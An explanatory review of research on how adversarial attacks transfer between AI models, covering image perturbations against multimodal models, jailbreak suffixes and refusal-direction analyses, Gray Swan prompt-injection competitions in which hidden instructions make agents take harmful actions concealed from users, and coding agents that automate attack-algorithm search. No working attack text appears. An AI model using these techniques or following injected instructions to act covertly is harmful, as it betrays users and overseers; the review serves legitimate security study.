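Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, found that a different kind of image attack transferred to six closed models. They altered a photograph so that a model would describe an unrelated photograph instead. The simplest version of the explanation would predict that image attacks of any kind rarely transfer to VLMs.

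The researchers made 1,000 pairs of pictures, each with an original and a target. They used five open surrogate models to change the original until the surrogates represented it much like the target. No colour value could move by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The search began with a coarse version of the target and gradually added detail, to match the general content before the fine texture. It also compared vectors from the middle layers of the surrogates, whereas earlier attacks had mostly used only the last layer.

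The researchers asked each closed model to write one short sentence describing the altered picture and another describing the target. A language model rated how similar the two descriptions were, from 0 to 1. The table gives the percentage of pairs that passed each threshold.

| Model | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 81.4 | 73.7 | 54.3 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8 | 40.8 | 31.8 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
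| Gemini 2.5 | 81.3 | 58.1 | 49.0 | 29.9 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 70.2 | 50.5 | 41.3 | 25.5 | 7.9 |
| Claude 4.6 | 69.2 | 51.4 | 41.9 | 25.0 | 9.0 |
| Claude 4.7 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 49.6 | 30.7 | 9.5 |

The main results use the 0.5 threshold, which is lenient. Under the judge's instructions, descriptions of the same subject score 0.5 to 0.7 if they miss details or take a different perspective, and 0.7 to 0.8 if they agree in core meaning. At a threshold of 0.7, the attack succeeded on about a third of pairs for GPT-5.4 and almost three quarters for GPT-4o. The steep fall in success at 0.9 is harder to interpret, because two accurate descriptions of the same photograph might not always score that high.

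Chance matches explain very little of this. An older attack called COA scored 0% on the same pairs across all six models, even at the lowest threshold, so descriptions of unrelated pictures almost never pass.

Newer models were not always more resistant. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 did better than older models from the same companies at most thresholds, but Claude 4.7 was 7.3 points more vulnerable than Claude 4.6 at the 0.5 threshold. With 1,000 pairs, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

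The search method also made a large difference. On GPT-5.4, the new method succeeded on 60.8% of pairs at the 0.5 threshold, compared with 23.0% for a 2025 method. In a smaller test on 100 pairs, Wang and colleagues removed the step that selects middle layers, and their success rate on GPT-5.4 fell from 69% to 36%. Someone who tested only the weaker methods might have concluded that GPT-5.4 was fairly robust. Weak search methods could also explain why the image jailbreaks from 2024 failed to transfer.

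Similarity between surrogate and target still mattered. Adding two more surrogates to the 2025 method, one of them a small InternVL3 model, raised its success by 23 points on the largest InternVL3 model and by 7 to 12 points on five other open models. The closed models' vision encoders are secret, so some of the transfer to them could also come from encoders that resemble the surrogates.

### Is changing a description easier than defeating a refusal?

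The two kinds of attack require different things of the target model. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a street so that a model describes a plate of food. Any capable VLM has already learned to describe pictures of food. If the altered picture makes its encoder produce roughly the vectors that a picture of food would, its connector and language model will produce a description of food. The attack needs the surrogates and the target to recognise food from similar visual features, but they don't have to use the same internal coordinates.

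A jailbreak image has no such natural counterpart, because no ordinary photograph makes a model answer every harmful request. The search has to find vectors that push a particular language model away from refusing, and it has to produce them through that model's connector. A different connector may turn the same image into vectors with no effect on refusal. On this view, images can transfer when they imitate content that all the models recognise, but tend to fail when they depend on one model's connector.

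This would reconcile the results, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it. Wang and colleagues made a new image for each pair, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues needed one image to work for many requests. The description attack also had to keep its changes small and imitate a real photograph, so its search had much less freedom, which could also explain the difference. A direct test would use the same surrogates, limit on pixel changes and targets for both kinds of attack.

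*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* makes a similar point about earlier image attacks that did transfer. Some used pictures with a recognisable meaning, some made the model produce generally toxic text but not follow harmful requests, and others aimed at one specific output. The researchers say it is unclear which of these differences matters most.

An attack that changes what a model perceives can cause harm even if the model's refusals still work. A driving system that mistakes an obstacle for open road, or a medical assistant that describes the wrong scan, may give a dangerous answer while following all of its rules. Wang and colleagues did not test refusals, so their success at changing descriptions is not evidence that the same images could get a model to explain how to build a weapon.

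One way to connect the two would be a harmless-looking photograph that the model reads as a page of instructions. This might work as a prompt injection, since the instructions would mean the same thing to every model that can read. Wang and colleagues report that their attack works less well when the target picture is full of text, especially if the original image has strong patterns. They give an example but do not measure how often this happens, so a better search might overcome it.

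The negative results may also not hold for larger models. Most of the VLMs that Schaeffer and colleagues attacked had language models of 2 to 13 billion parameters. Some researchers argue that models represent the world more similarly as they grow. If they are right, and the similarity extends to the directions that models use, attacks on representations should transfer more often between large models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* raises this possibility but does not test it. Its VLM experiments cover only models with a separate connector, and it notes that most of the largest models now learn from pictures and text together, as Chameleon did.

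## What predicts transfer between two language models?

An attacker targeting a closed language model can choose from many open models as surrogates, and some will work much better than others. Angell and colleagues looked for measurable properties that distinguish the good surrogates. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 adversarial inputs, and sent each input ten times to each of 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model served as a surrogate for the other 19, giving 380 ordered pairs.

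The inputs came from an existing benchmark, StrongREJECT, not from a new search on each surrogate. The main experiment therefore tested whether inputs that work well on one model also tend to work on another.

### Strength on one model and success on another

A language model scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). An attack's strength on the surrogate is its mean score over ten answers. The attack succeeds on the target if at least one of the target's ten answers scores 0.5 or higher.

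For nearly one input in five, scores across the ten sampled answers ranged from 0 to 1, so with a single answer the same attack could have scored 0 or 1. But taking the highest score is lenient, because it gives each attack ten chances to succeed.

The researchers then measured how well an attack's strength on the surrogate predicts its success on the target, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack that succeeded on the target was stronger on the surrogate than a randomly chosen attack that failed. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the surrogate predicts success no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that every successful attack was stronger on the surrogate than every failed one.

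The AUROC is not a transfer rate, as an invented example with five attacks shows.

| Attack | Strength on A | Result on B | Result on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Succeeds | Fails |
| 2 | 0.7 | Fails | Succeeds |
| 3 | 0.5 | Fails | Succeeds |
| 4 | 0.3 | Fails | Succeeds |
| 5 | 0.1 | Fails | Succeeds |

Only 20% of the attacks succeed on B, but the AUROC is 1 because the one that succeeds is the strongest on A. On C, 80% succeed and the AUROC is 0. C is more vulnerable than B, but an attack's strength on A is a much better guide to whether it will work on B. With a high AUROC, an attacker can use results on A to choose which attacks to try first, but the AUROC doesn't measure how many will work.

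Angell and colleagues averaged the AUROC over the two directions for each pair of models. An average of 0.7 could come from 0.7 in both directions, or from 0.9 in one and 0.5 in the other, so readers cannot tell from the average whether one model is a better surrogate than the other.

### Do the models group the same prompts together?

To measure how similar two models are, the researchers gave both of them the same 10,000 harmless prompts. They recorded each model's representation of the last token of every prompt, about 80% of the way through the model's layers. For each prompt, they then found the 100 other prompts with the closest representations. The similarity of two models is

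number of neighbour links found in both models / number found in at least one.

Suppose there are only four prompts, about bread, cake, engines and brakes, and each links to its single nearest neighbour. Model A pairs bread with cake and engines with brakes, which makes four links because each prompt in a pair points to the other. Model B has the same links except that brakes points to bread. Across both models there are five distinct links, and three of them are shared, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

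This measure works even if the models' vectors have different lengths, because it compares lists of neighbours rather than the vectors themselves. The researchers used harmless prompts so that the measure would not just reflect similar refusals. However, they chose the 80% depth because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes similarity look like a slightly better predictor than it is.

No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC. Among pairs with low similarity, AUROC varied and was sometimes high. High similarity was therefore a fairly reliable sign that strong attacks on one model would tend to work on the other, but low similarity did not rule this out. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the correlation loose.

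The relationship between similarity and averaged AUROC was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models were that large. Both measures are the same in either direction, so six models give only 15 distinct pairs. Three of the six are versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters and two are versions of Qwen 2.5, so four of the 15 pairs are within a family. A few closely related models could therefore have a large influence on the trend.

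Model family complicates the results for the full set too. Angell pointed out that models from the same family tend to be more similar, perhaps because they share training data or because one was trained on another's outputs, and that similarity may be a proxy for the real cause of transfer. For example, shared safety training could make two models vulnerable to the same attacks and also give them similar representations. Models that share a base are an extreme case. *One Leak Away* (2025) used the activations of a Llama 2 chat model to predict whether jailbreaks would transfer to a fine-tuned version, and was right about 75% of the time.

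Ability could also account for part of the correlation. Some of the 33 strategies encode the request in a cipher, and a model that cannot decode it cannot give a harmful answer. Some attacks would therefore work on two capable models but fail on a weak one, and the capable models may also group ordinary prompts in similar ways. The final version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that attacks using personas transferred far more often than those using ciphers. Its explanation is that natural language draws on representations that models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of particular models. But differences in decoding ability would produce much the same pattern.

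A listener at the talk gave a case in which similarity would mislead. A Llama model would represent harmless prompts in almost the same way before and after refusal training, but would respond very differently to harmful ones. The listener suggested comparing the models on harmful or borderline requests instead. Angell replied that harmless prompts are a harder test of the hypothesis, so a correlation found with them is stronger evidence. That is a fair reason to take the correlation seriously, but the Llama case would still be an exception to it. A measure based on borderline requests might well work better for choosing a surrogate.

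### Making two models more similar

Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity itself affects transfer, or only stands in for something else, by increasing it through distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. They trained three students, which served as surrogates, on target teachers from other model families, using only the teachers' answers to harmless requests.

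Similarity rose in all three pairs. The largest increase, from 0.28 to 0.42, came from training a Qwen model on a Gemma model's answers. Since every prompt has 100 neighbours in each model, the average number shared by the two models rose from about 44 to 59. Two unrelated lists would share about one neighbour. The other pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Distillation between members of the same family had almost no effect on similarity, possibly because it had little room to rise.

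Attacks that were strong on the student after distillation succeeded more on the teacher than attacks that were strong on the student before it. This held for both the StrongREJECT inputs and new suffixes that the researchers built on each student. The teacher had not changed, so the increase must come from what the student learned from it.

The new suffixes are stronger evidence than the StrongREJECT result. The StrongREJECT inputs and the teacher were the same before and after distillation, so distillation could only change which inputs counted as strong on the student. The improvement means that the student became a better guide to the teacher's weaknesses. But this could be partly because the student became harder to break in general, since the few attacks that remained strong on it might work on almost any model. In the suffix experiment, searching with the distilled student produced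 different attacks, and these worked better on the teacher. However, the researchers tried only one kind of search.

The experiment shows that training on a teacher's harmless answers can increase transfer, but it is weaker evidence that the change in neighbours caused the increase. Similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, while transfer followed a somewhat different pattern. The researchers suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. Distillation may also have changed the student's style of answering or the kinds of request it tends to accept. Training a student in the same way on an unrelated model's answers would help separate these explanations. If attacks developed on that student also worked better on the original teacher, similarity to that teacher would not explain the improvement.

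### The refusal direction

A single similarity score cannot explain why one suffix transfers and another, built on the same model, does not. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* looked for an explanation in the target model's internals, using four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters (Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna). For each of 100 harmful requests, the researchers ran the GCG search from 100 random starting points, producing 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, or 990,000 combinations per model. A language model judged the answers, and a person who checked 2,000 of its verdicts agreed with 98.65% of them.

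The analysis relies on the refusal direction, which earlier research had identified. To find it, the researchers averaged a model's activations over a set of harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first:

r = average(harmful) − average(harmless).

Adding this vector to the model's activations makes it refuse even harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often. The direction therefore helps produce refusals and does not just accompany them.

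Let a be the activations for a request on its own and b the activations for the same request with a suffix. The study calculated three quantities:

- Refusal connectivity is a·r, which measures how far the plain request lies along the refusal direction.
- Suffix push is a·r − b·r, the distance by which the suffix moves the request back along that direction.
- Orthogonal shift is the length of the part of b − a at right angles to r, which measures how far the suffix moves the request sideways.

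Suppose activations have only two dimensions and r is (1, 0). If the suffix moves a request's activation from (5, 2) to (1, 5), the request's refusal connectivity is 5, the suffix push is 4 and the orthogonal shift is 3.

The researchers used all three quantities together to predict whether a suffix would work on a request it was not built for. The table shows the effect of raising each quantity by one standard deviation while the others stay at their averages. Positive numbers mean success becomes more likely. The scale is logarithmic, so an effect of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and an effect of 3 by about 20.

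| Quantity | Qwen 2.5 (3B) | Vicuna (13B) | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

Suffix push had a clear positive effect on success in every model and was the strongest predictor in all but Vicuna. For a typical request and suffix, one extra standard deviation of push raises the predicted chance of success from about 3% to 39% on Qwen, but only from about 0.1% to 0.4% on Llama 3.2.

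Refusal connectivity predicted success on its own only for Vicuna. For Qwen and Llama 2, the effect appeared once the analysis also included push. This makes sense because a request's final position along the refusal direction is its starting position minus the push, so if two requests receive the same push, the one that started further along ends up closer to refusal. The effect for Vicuna may be large simply because Vicuna answers some harmful requests without any suffix. The analysis included all 100 requests, so the attack may not have caused some of the "successes".

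The orthogonal shift is harder to interpret. When analysed alone, it was associated with greater attack success in all four models, but in the combined analysis the association became negative for Vicuna and Llama 2.

Suffixes transferred slightly better between requests with similar meanings, but similarity explained at most about 5% of the variation in success, even when the researchers measured it with the model's own activations. The three internal quantities and their interactions explained between 19% and 69%. This comparison is rough because the two analyses were set up differently, but the gap is large. The small effect of meaning fits the earlier finding by Ben-Tov and colleagues that many suffixes built for one request also work on unrelated ones.

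Other kinds of jailbreak may also work by suppressing refusal. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a vector from the activations produced by one type of jailbreak and used it to make quite different types less effective. They suggest the types may share an internal mechanism. But the vector may simply have made the model more likely to refuse, which would weaken almost any jailbreak, however it worked.

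An attacker cannot use suffix push to choose an attack on a closed model, because calculating it requires the model's activations for that request and suffix. The regressions also show only correlation. The activations come from the end of the prompt, just before the answer begins, so a large push may partly reflect that the model is already about to comply.

### A stronger source or a weaker target?

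Most of these results concern transfer between requests within one model. For transfer between models, the study analysed only Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2, the more resistant of the two, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama 3.2. Success from Llama 3.2 to Qwen was again associated with greater push and lower refusal connectivity. There were too few successes from Qwen to Llama 3.2 to find any significant effect.

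One explanation is that a suffix has to be strong to work on a resistant model, and strong suffixes transfer better. This fits Angell and colleagues' finding that strength on the surrogate helps predict success. But Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to attack with its own suffixes, so it might have been vulnerable to suffixes from any source. One pair of models isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but researchers could test them by building suffixes on several surrogates of varying resistance and trying them all on the same target.

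Resistant models may not be the best surrogates, even if they produce better attacks. Meade and colleagues found that GCG often failed to break their most resistant models, and a failed search leaves no attack to transfer. The best surrogate may be a model that the search can break, but only with difficulty.

### Must the models share their representations?

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* proves that an attack on the input transfers perfectly between two networks that compute the same function, even if their representations differ. This seems to conflict with the findings above that similar representations predict which text attacks transfer.

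The conflict mostly disappears because "similar" means different things in the two cases. Neighbour overlap, like CKA, is unaffected by rotations and reflections, whereas an attack on activations depends on them. For example, the two networks that stored an input as (3, 5) and (5, 3) have a neighbour overlap of 1 because swapping the numbers does not change the distance between any two inputs.

A suffix transfers between two language models if, when each model processes it, the model's activations move away from its own refusal direction. The two refusal directions may have nothing in common as lists of numbers, so a text attack doesn't have to move both models' activations in the same direction. The later paper *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* makes a related point by contrasting text, which models receive in a shared form, with images, which pass through a different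 connector in each model.

Neighbour overlap is better understood as a sign that two models process text in similar ways than as a requirement for transfer. Suppose two networks each store two numbers and output only the first, but the second network stores the other number at 100 times its original size. Their outputs are identical, so every input attack transfers, but their neighbours may be completely different because the enlarged number dominates the distances. This case is extreme, but it shows how some of the dissimilar pairs that Angell and colleagues tested could still have had a high AUROC.

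High overlap does not guarantee transfer either, as the example of a model before and after refusal training shows. Overlap on harmless prompts may indicate that two models process a role-play scenario in much the same way, but the attack's success also depends on how safety training has changed each model's response to such scenarios.

### From open models to frontier systems

The models in both studies differ from frontier systems in size, training and the protections around them. Angell and colleagues tested 20 text-only models, the newest of which, Llama 3.3, came out in December 2024. They say their findings may not hold for vision-language models or for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their distillation experiment used models of up to 27 billion parameters, and the suffix study used models of up to 13 billion.

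The tighter correlation among larger models could mean that similarity predicts transfer better as models grow. But six models from three families are too few to show whether this would hold for much larger ones, especially since the family relationships could produce the same trend.

Angell said in the talk that suffixes like those from GCG no longer work well on most models and that persona attacks are probably the most successful type. The refusal direction may still matter for persona attacks, but the detailed measurements of push and shift come from GCG suffixes on small models.

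Calculating neighbour overlap requires a model's activations, so only the provider can do it for a closed model. The provider could compare its model with popular open ones to see which would make the most dangerous surrogates. The measure would not account for the filters around that model.

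## What do attacks written by people show about transfer?

Most of the attacks described so far came from a search algorithm with white-box access to a surrogate model. People can write attacks without this access by trying a text, reading the model's answer, and rewording the text until it works. Two public competitions collected many such attacks. The organisers then ran the successful ones on other models, including closed models from most of the leading developers.

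The targets were AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as an email account or a command line. The security company Gray Swan hosted both competitions, with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several of the companies whose models were attacked.

### 272,000 attempts on 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes the more recent competition, which lasted three weeks. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

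Each scenario placed an agent partway through a task for its user. The participant wrote part of the next content the agent would read, such as an email, a comment in a code file or a web advertisement. An attack succeeded only if these hidden instructions made the agent take a specific harmful action and, in most scenarios, the agent's final reply gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action in 39 of the 41 scenarios, for example by looking for a particular tool call. This leaves less room for judge error than in jailbreak studies.

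Success rates ranged from 0.5% of all attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants sent only a quarter of their attempts for judging, and about 13% of those succeeded.

The organisers asked providers to turn off their filters, so a deployed service could do better than these rates suggest.

Unlike a real attacker, participants also saw the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. The set-up probably helped attacks transfer as well, because every model faced the same conversation and tools. An attack that named the right tool for one model named it for all of them, whereas two companies' products may have quite different tools.

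### Attacks that broke the most robust model

To measure transfer, the researchers took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once on 15 models: the original 13, Gemini 3 Pro, and a second version of Kimi K2. They left out some attacks for four models that cannot read images. Success rates ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

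These rates are much higher than in the competition because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model. Each model's rate also includes the attacks that had originally broken it. Opus 4.5's rate of 2.5% is about 67 successes, and at least 22 of them came from the 44 attacks that had originally broken it. Without those 44 attacks, its rate is at most about 1.7%.

The table groups the attacks by the model they first broke.

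| Model first broken | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (repeat) | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | more than 10% | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | more than 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) contributed to the analysis. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes transfer as one-way, from more robust models to less robust ones. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit basic flaws in how models follow instructions, while many attacks on weaker models rely on simpler tricks.

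The asymmetry alone is weak evidence for this, because it would appear even if all the models had the same flaw. Suppose there are ten attacks, ranked by strength. Model X falls to the strongest eight and model Y only to the strongest one. The attack that broke Y also breaks X, so transfer from Y to X is 100%. Only one of the eight attacks that broke X also breaks Y, so transfer in the other direction is 12.5%. In general, if people try the same pool of attacks on both models and the results are repeatable,

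(transfer from Y to X) ÷ (transfer from X to Y) = (success rate on X) ÷ (success rate on Y).

With the competition's rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5, the ratio would be 17 to 1.

The high success rates of the 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 are more informative. On Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, these attacks succeeded at least 44% of the time, compared with 16% for the whole set. Participants could not practise on Gemini 3 Pro, so this is fairly good evidence that attacks on one robust model carry over to another company's model.

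It is harder to tell how much of this is due to the attacks themselves, because participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. If those 13 scenarios were easy to break on every model, attacks from them would do well everywhere. But easy scenarios cannot explain why the attacks from Qwen failed on Opus 4.5. If those attacks were spread evenly across scenarios, nearly 90 of the 276 came from scenarios in which Opus 4.5 could be broken, and the success rate was still 0%. Comparing attacks from both models within the same scenarios would show how much the choice of scenario matters.

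Participants could also carry ideas from one model to another. The "source" of an attack is the model it broke, but its writer may have practised on other models. Someone might refine a text on several weaker models before it broke Opus 4.5, and the finished attack would then already work on the others. This resembles an ensemble attack more than transfer from a single surrogate, and it would inflate transfer in the direction the researchers observed. It cannot fully explain such asymmetries, because optimised suffixes built on one model at a time showed a similar asymmetry between Llama 3.2 and Qwen.

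Randomness, by contrast, makes transfer look weaker. Many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had originally broken. The repeat rate was at least 50% for the Claude and GPT models. An attack that works half the time on both its source model and a new model has a measured transfer rate of 50%, even though it is equally effective on both. The rates of 44% to 81% may therefore mean that the attacks from Opus 4.5 worked about as well on other models as on Opus 4.5 itself.

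However, the sample is only 44 attacks. Even if they were independent, the 95% interval around a rate of 44% would run from about 30% to 59%. They were probably not independent, since the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of all activity in the competition.

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) concludes that an attacker who cracks the most robust model can probably crack every other one. The lead author wrote the post for Gray Swan, which sells security testing. The conclusion is plausible if the attacker has all 44 attacks and can try them in turn, but a single attack, tried once, failed between 19% and 56% of the time.

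### Templates that worked in many scenarios

Dziemian and colleagues also looked for nearly identical attacks that had worked in different scenarios. They converted each successful attack into a vector representing its meaning and linked pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Five groups of linked attacks each covered at least three scenarios.

| Attacks in the group | Scenarios | Models | Participants who wrote them |
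|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Each group is close to a universal trigger, except that the writer changes a sentence or a few words to suit each scenario. In the largest group, one person's template worked in about half of the scenarios and on models from several companies. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness lies in something the models have in common, such as how developers train them to follow instructions.

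A group's reach is easy to overestimate. Twenty-one scenarios and nine models make 189 combinations, and 63 attacks can cover at most a third of them. The counts also leave out failed attempts, so a template that worked on the first try in every scenario would look the same as one that needed hundreds of tries. Four of the groups came from one person each, so their size partly reflects how persistently that person reused a text.

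The group of 19 attacks differs because nine people wrote nearly the same text. They may have found the same weakness separately, or they may all have known the same published technique.

Broader strategies did not carry over easily between types of agent. The researchers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies and ranked them separately for agents that call tools, agents that write code and agents that operate a computer screen. Only one strategy ranked in the top three for more than one type of agent.

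### The larger competition of 2025

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the earlier competition, which ran for a month in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and over 62,000 of those attempts succeeded. Participants tried to make agents leak private information, produce forbidden content, pursue forbidden goals or take forbidden actions. They could talk to the agent directly or hide instructions in material it read, and they did not have to conceal the result from a user.

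Gray Swan reported success rates of 1.47% to 6.49%, depending on the model. The later competition had a similar range, but the tasks and rules differed too much for this to show whether models had become safer. Hidden instructions succeeded far more often than direct attacks, at 27.1% compared with 5.7%. Those two rates must have been calculated from a different count than the overall totals, since 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only 3.4%.

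To test transfer, the researchers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge and kept up to five for each pairing of model and scenario. They ran the resulting 4,700 attacks on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario.

The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the competition. As with Gemini 3 Pro a year later, participants could not have tuned their attacks on these two models, so this is cleaner evidence of transfer than results between models in the competition.

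The 2025 results showed the same asymmetry as the later ones, with attacks that broke the more robust models tending to work on the less robust ones. Models from the same developer also had similar weaknesses. The paper shows the individual transfer rates only as shades on a heat map. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the competition, Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks work across models.

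*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports how often a template succeeds when someone tries it in every scenario, which the group sizes from 2026 don't measure. One template, which needed only the harmful request filled in, worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. These results don't include any of the Claude models, which were the most robust in the competition.

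Some participants fooled the automatic judges with outputs that met the wording of the success criteria but not their purpose. These attacks could transfer very well, because even a safe model may produce a harmless output that is wrongly counted as a violation. The stricter judge probably removed many of them from the transfer test. The problem is probably smaller in the 2026 results, which relied more on programs to check what the agent had done.

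### Old attacks on newer models

A model's apparent safety depends heavily on which attacks it faces and how many. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% of attempts succeeded in the 2026 competition and 2.5% of the attacks succeeded in the rerun. On another Gray Swan benchmark, made up of strong attacks, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance of success, those rates would have been 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The much lower actual rate after a hundred suggests that the model resisted some scenarios almost completely, however many attacks it faced.

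Gray Swan has since repeated the competition, and developers now use the attacks to test new models. Attacks that people wrote for a round in the first quarter of 2026 still worked months later on models that had not been in the competition. Anthropic published the results that July in its safety report on Claude Opus 5. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time on Opus 5, 5.5% on Opus 4.8, 16.5% on Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% on Luna, a less robust version of GPT-5.6.

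Anthropic warns in the same report that a model can do well against known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones. Its own models may also have had an advantage. According to Dziemian, each developer in the competition published in March receives the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and can train against them. Only the British and American government institutes receive the full set. Anthropic is therefore the only developer that receives the attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, which are the most likely to work on its competitors' models.

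## Can the search for transferable attacks be automated?

The participants in these competitions tried a text, read the answer and tried again. Computers have gradually taken over more of this work. In the older methods, a person writes the search procedure and a computer runs it. In GCG, for example, the computer finds words for a suffix by swapping them according to a rule it cannot change.

PAIR and similar methods use a language model to write the attack prompts. They need only black-box access, but a person still decides what feedback the model receives and when it stops. More recently, researchers have let coding agents rewrite the search procedure too. Several groups took the idea from autoresearch, a March 2026 project by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model and checks whether the result has improved.

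To search for attacks, the agent proposes a change to the attack program, implements it, scores the new version on a set of training cases, and uses the scores to choose the next change. The researchers then test the best versions on cases the agent has never seen.

The held-out test is essential because a long search will turn up something that looks good by chance. Suppose an agent writes 100 programs that each succeed half the time. If it tries each one on 20 cases, the best will probably succeed on 15 or 16. On 20 new cases, that program will succeed on about 10.

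### An attack algorithm that carried over

In *Claudini*, a preprint posted in March 2026 and later revised, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues used such a loop to look for better attack algorithms. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 33 earlier algorithms, their results, and a script that ran any new algorithm with a fixed amount of computing. The model worked through Claude Code, a tool that lets it write and run programs.

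The agent practised on an artificial task, making a small open model write a string of random tokens. A random string has no meaning to exploit, so an algorithm can succeed only by searching well. Over 100 experiments, the agent worked on a Qwen model, then a Llama 2 model, then a Gemma model, each with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers switched models whenever progress stalled.

For comparison, the researchers tuned 25 of the earlier algorithms with Optuna, a standard program for finding good settings, running 100 trials for each. The agent's sixth version already beat the best of those 2,500 trials.

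The researchers then tried the best algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model adversarially trained to resist prompt injection. It belongs to the Llama 3 family, which the agent had not practised on. An attack succeeded if text in an untrusted document made the model write one fixed word instead of following its user's instruction. The agent's best algorithm succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best earlier method, after tuning, succeeded on 41 (82%). This gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

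Only the algorithm carried over to the new model, where it had to run again using that model's gradients and produced new attack text. The result shows that a search procedure that works well on some models can also work well on a very different one. Because this is a direct attack, in the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues, it does not show that the large model shares a weakness with the three small ones.

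An outsider therefore cannot run this algorithm on a closed model. They could run it on an open surrogate and send the finished suffix to the closed model. But a better score on the surrogate does not guarantee better transfer, as Zou and colleagues found when they ran their search for longer.

In a separate run, the agent directly targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model for detecting unsafe messages. Its best algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 held-out requests, compared with 48% for the best earlier algorithm.

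### How much did the agent invent?

To test how much the agent relied on earlier work, the researchers repeated the random-string search with GCG as the only starting method. Both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did better with the full library. On the training strings, the best loss for Opus 4.6 was 2.12 without the library and 0.12 with it, and the best loss for GPT-5.5 was 6.03 without it and 1.06 with it. The scale is logarithmic, and a loss of zero would mean that the attacked model was certain to write the target string.

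Even in the reduced run, the agents could draw on earlier work because they had internet access. Opus found another published method online and used it. Opus reached a loss of 2.12, which was better than the strongest earlier algorithm with its original settings (3.78) but worse than the same algorithm after tuning with Optuna (1.70).

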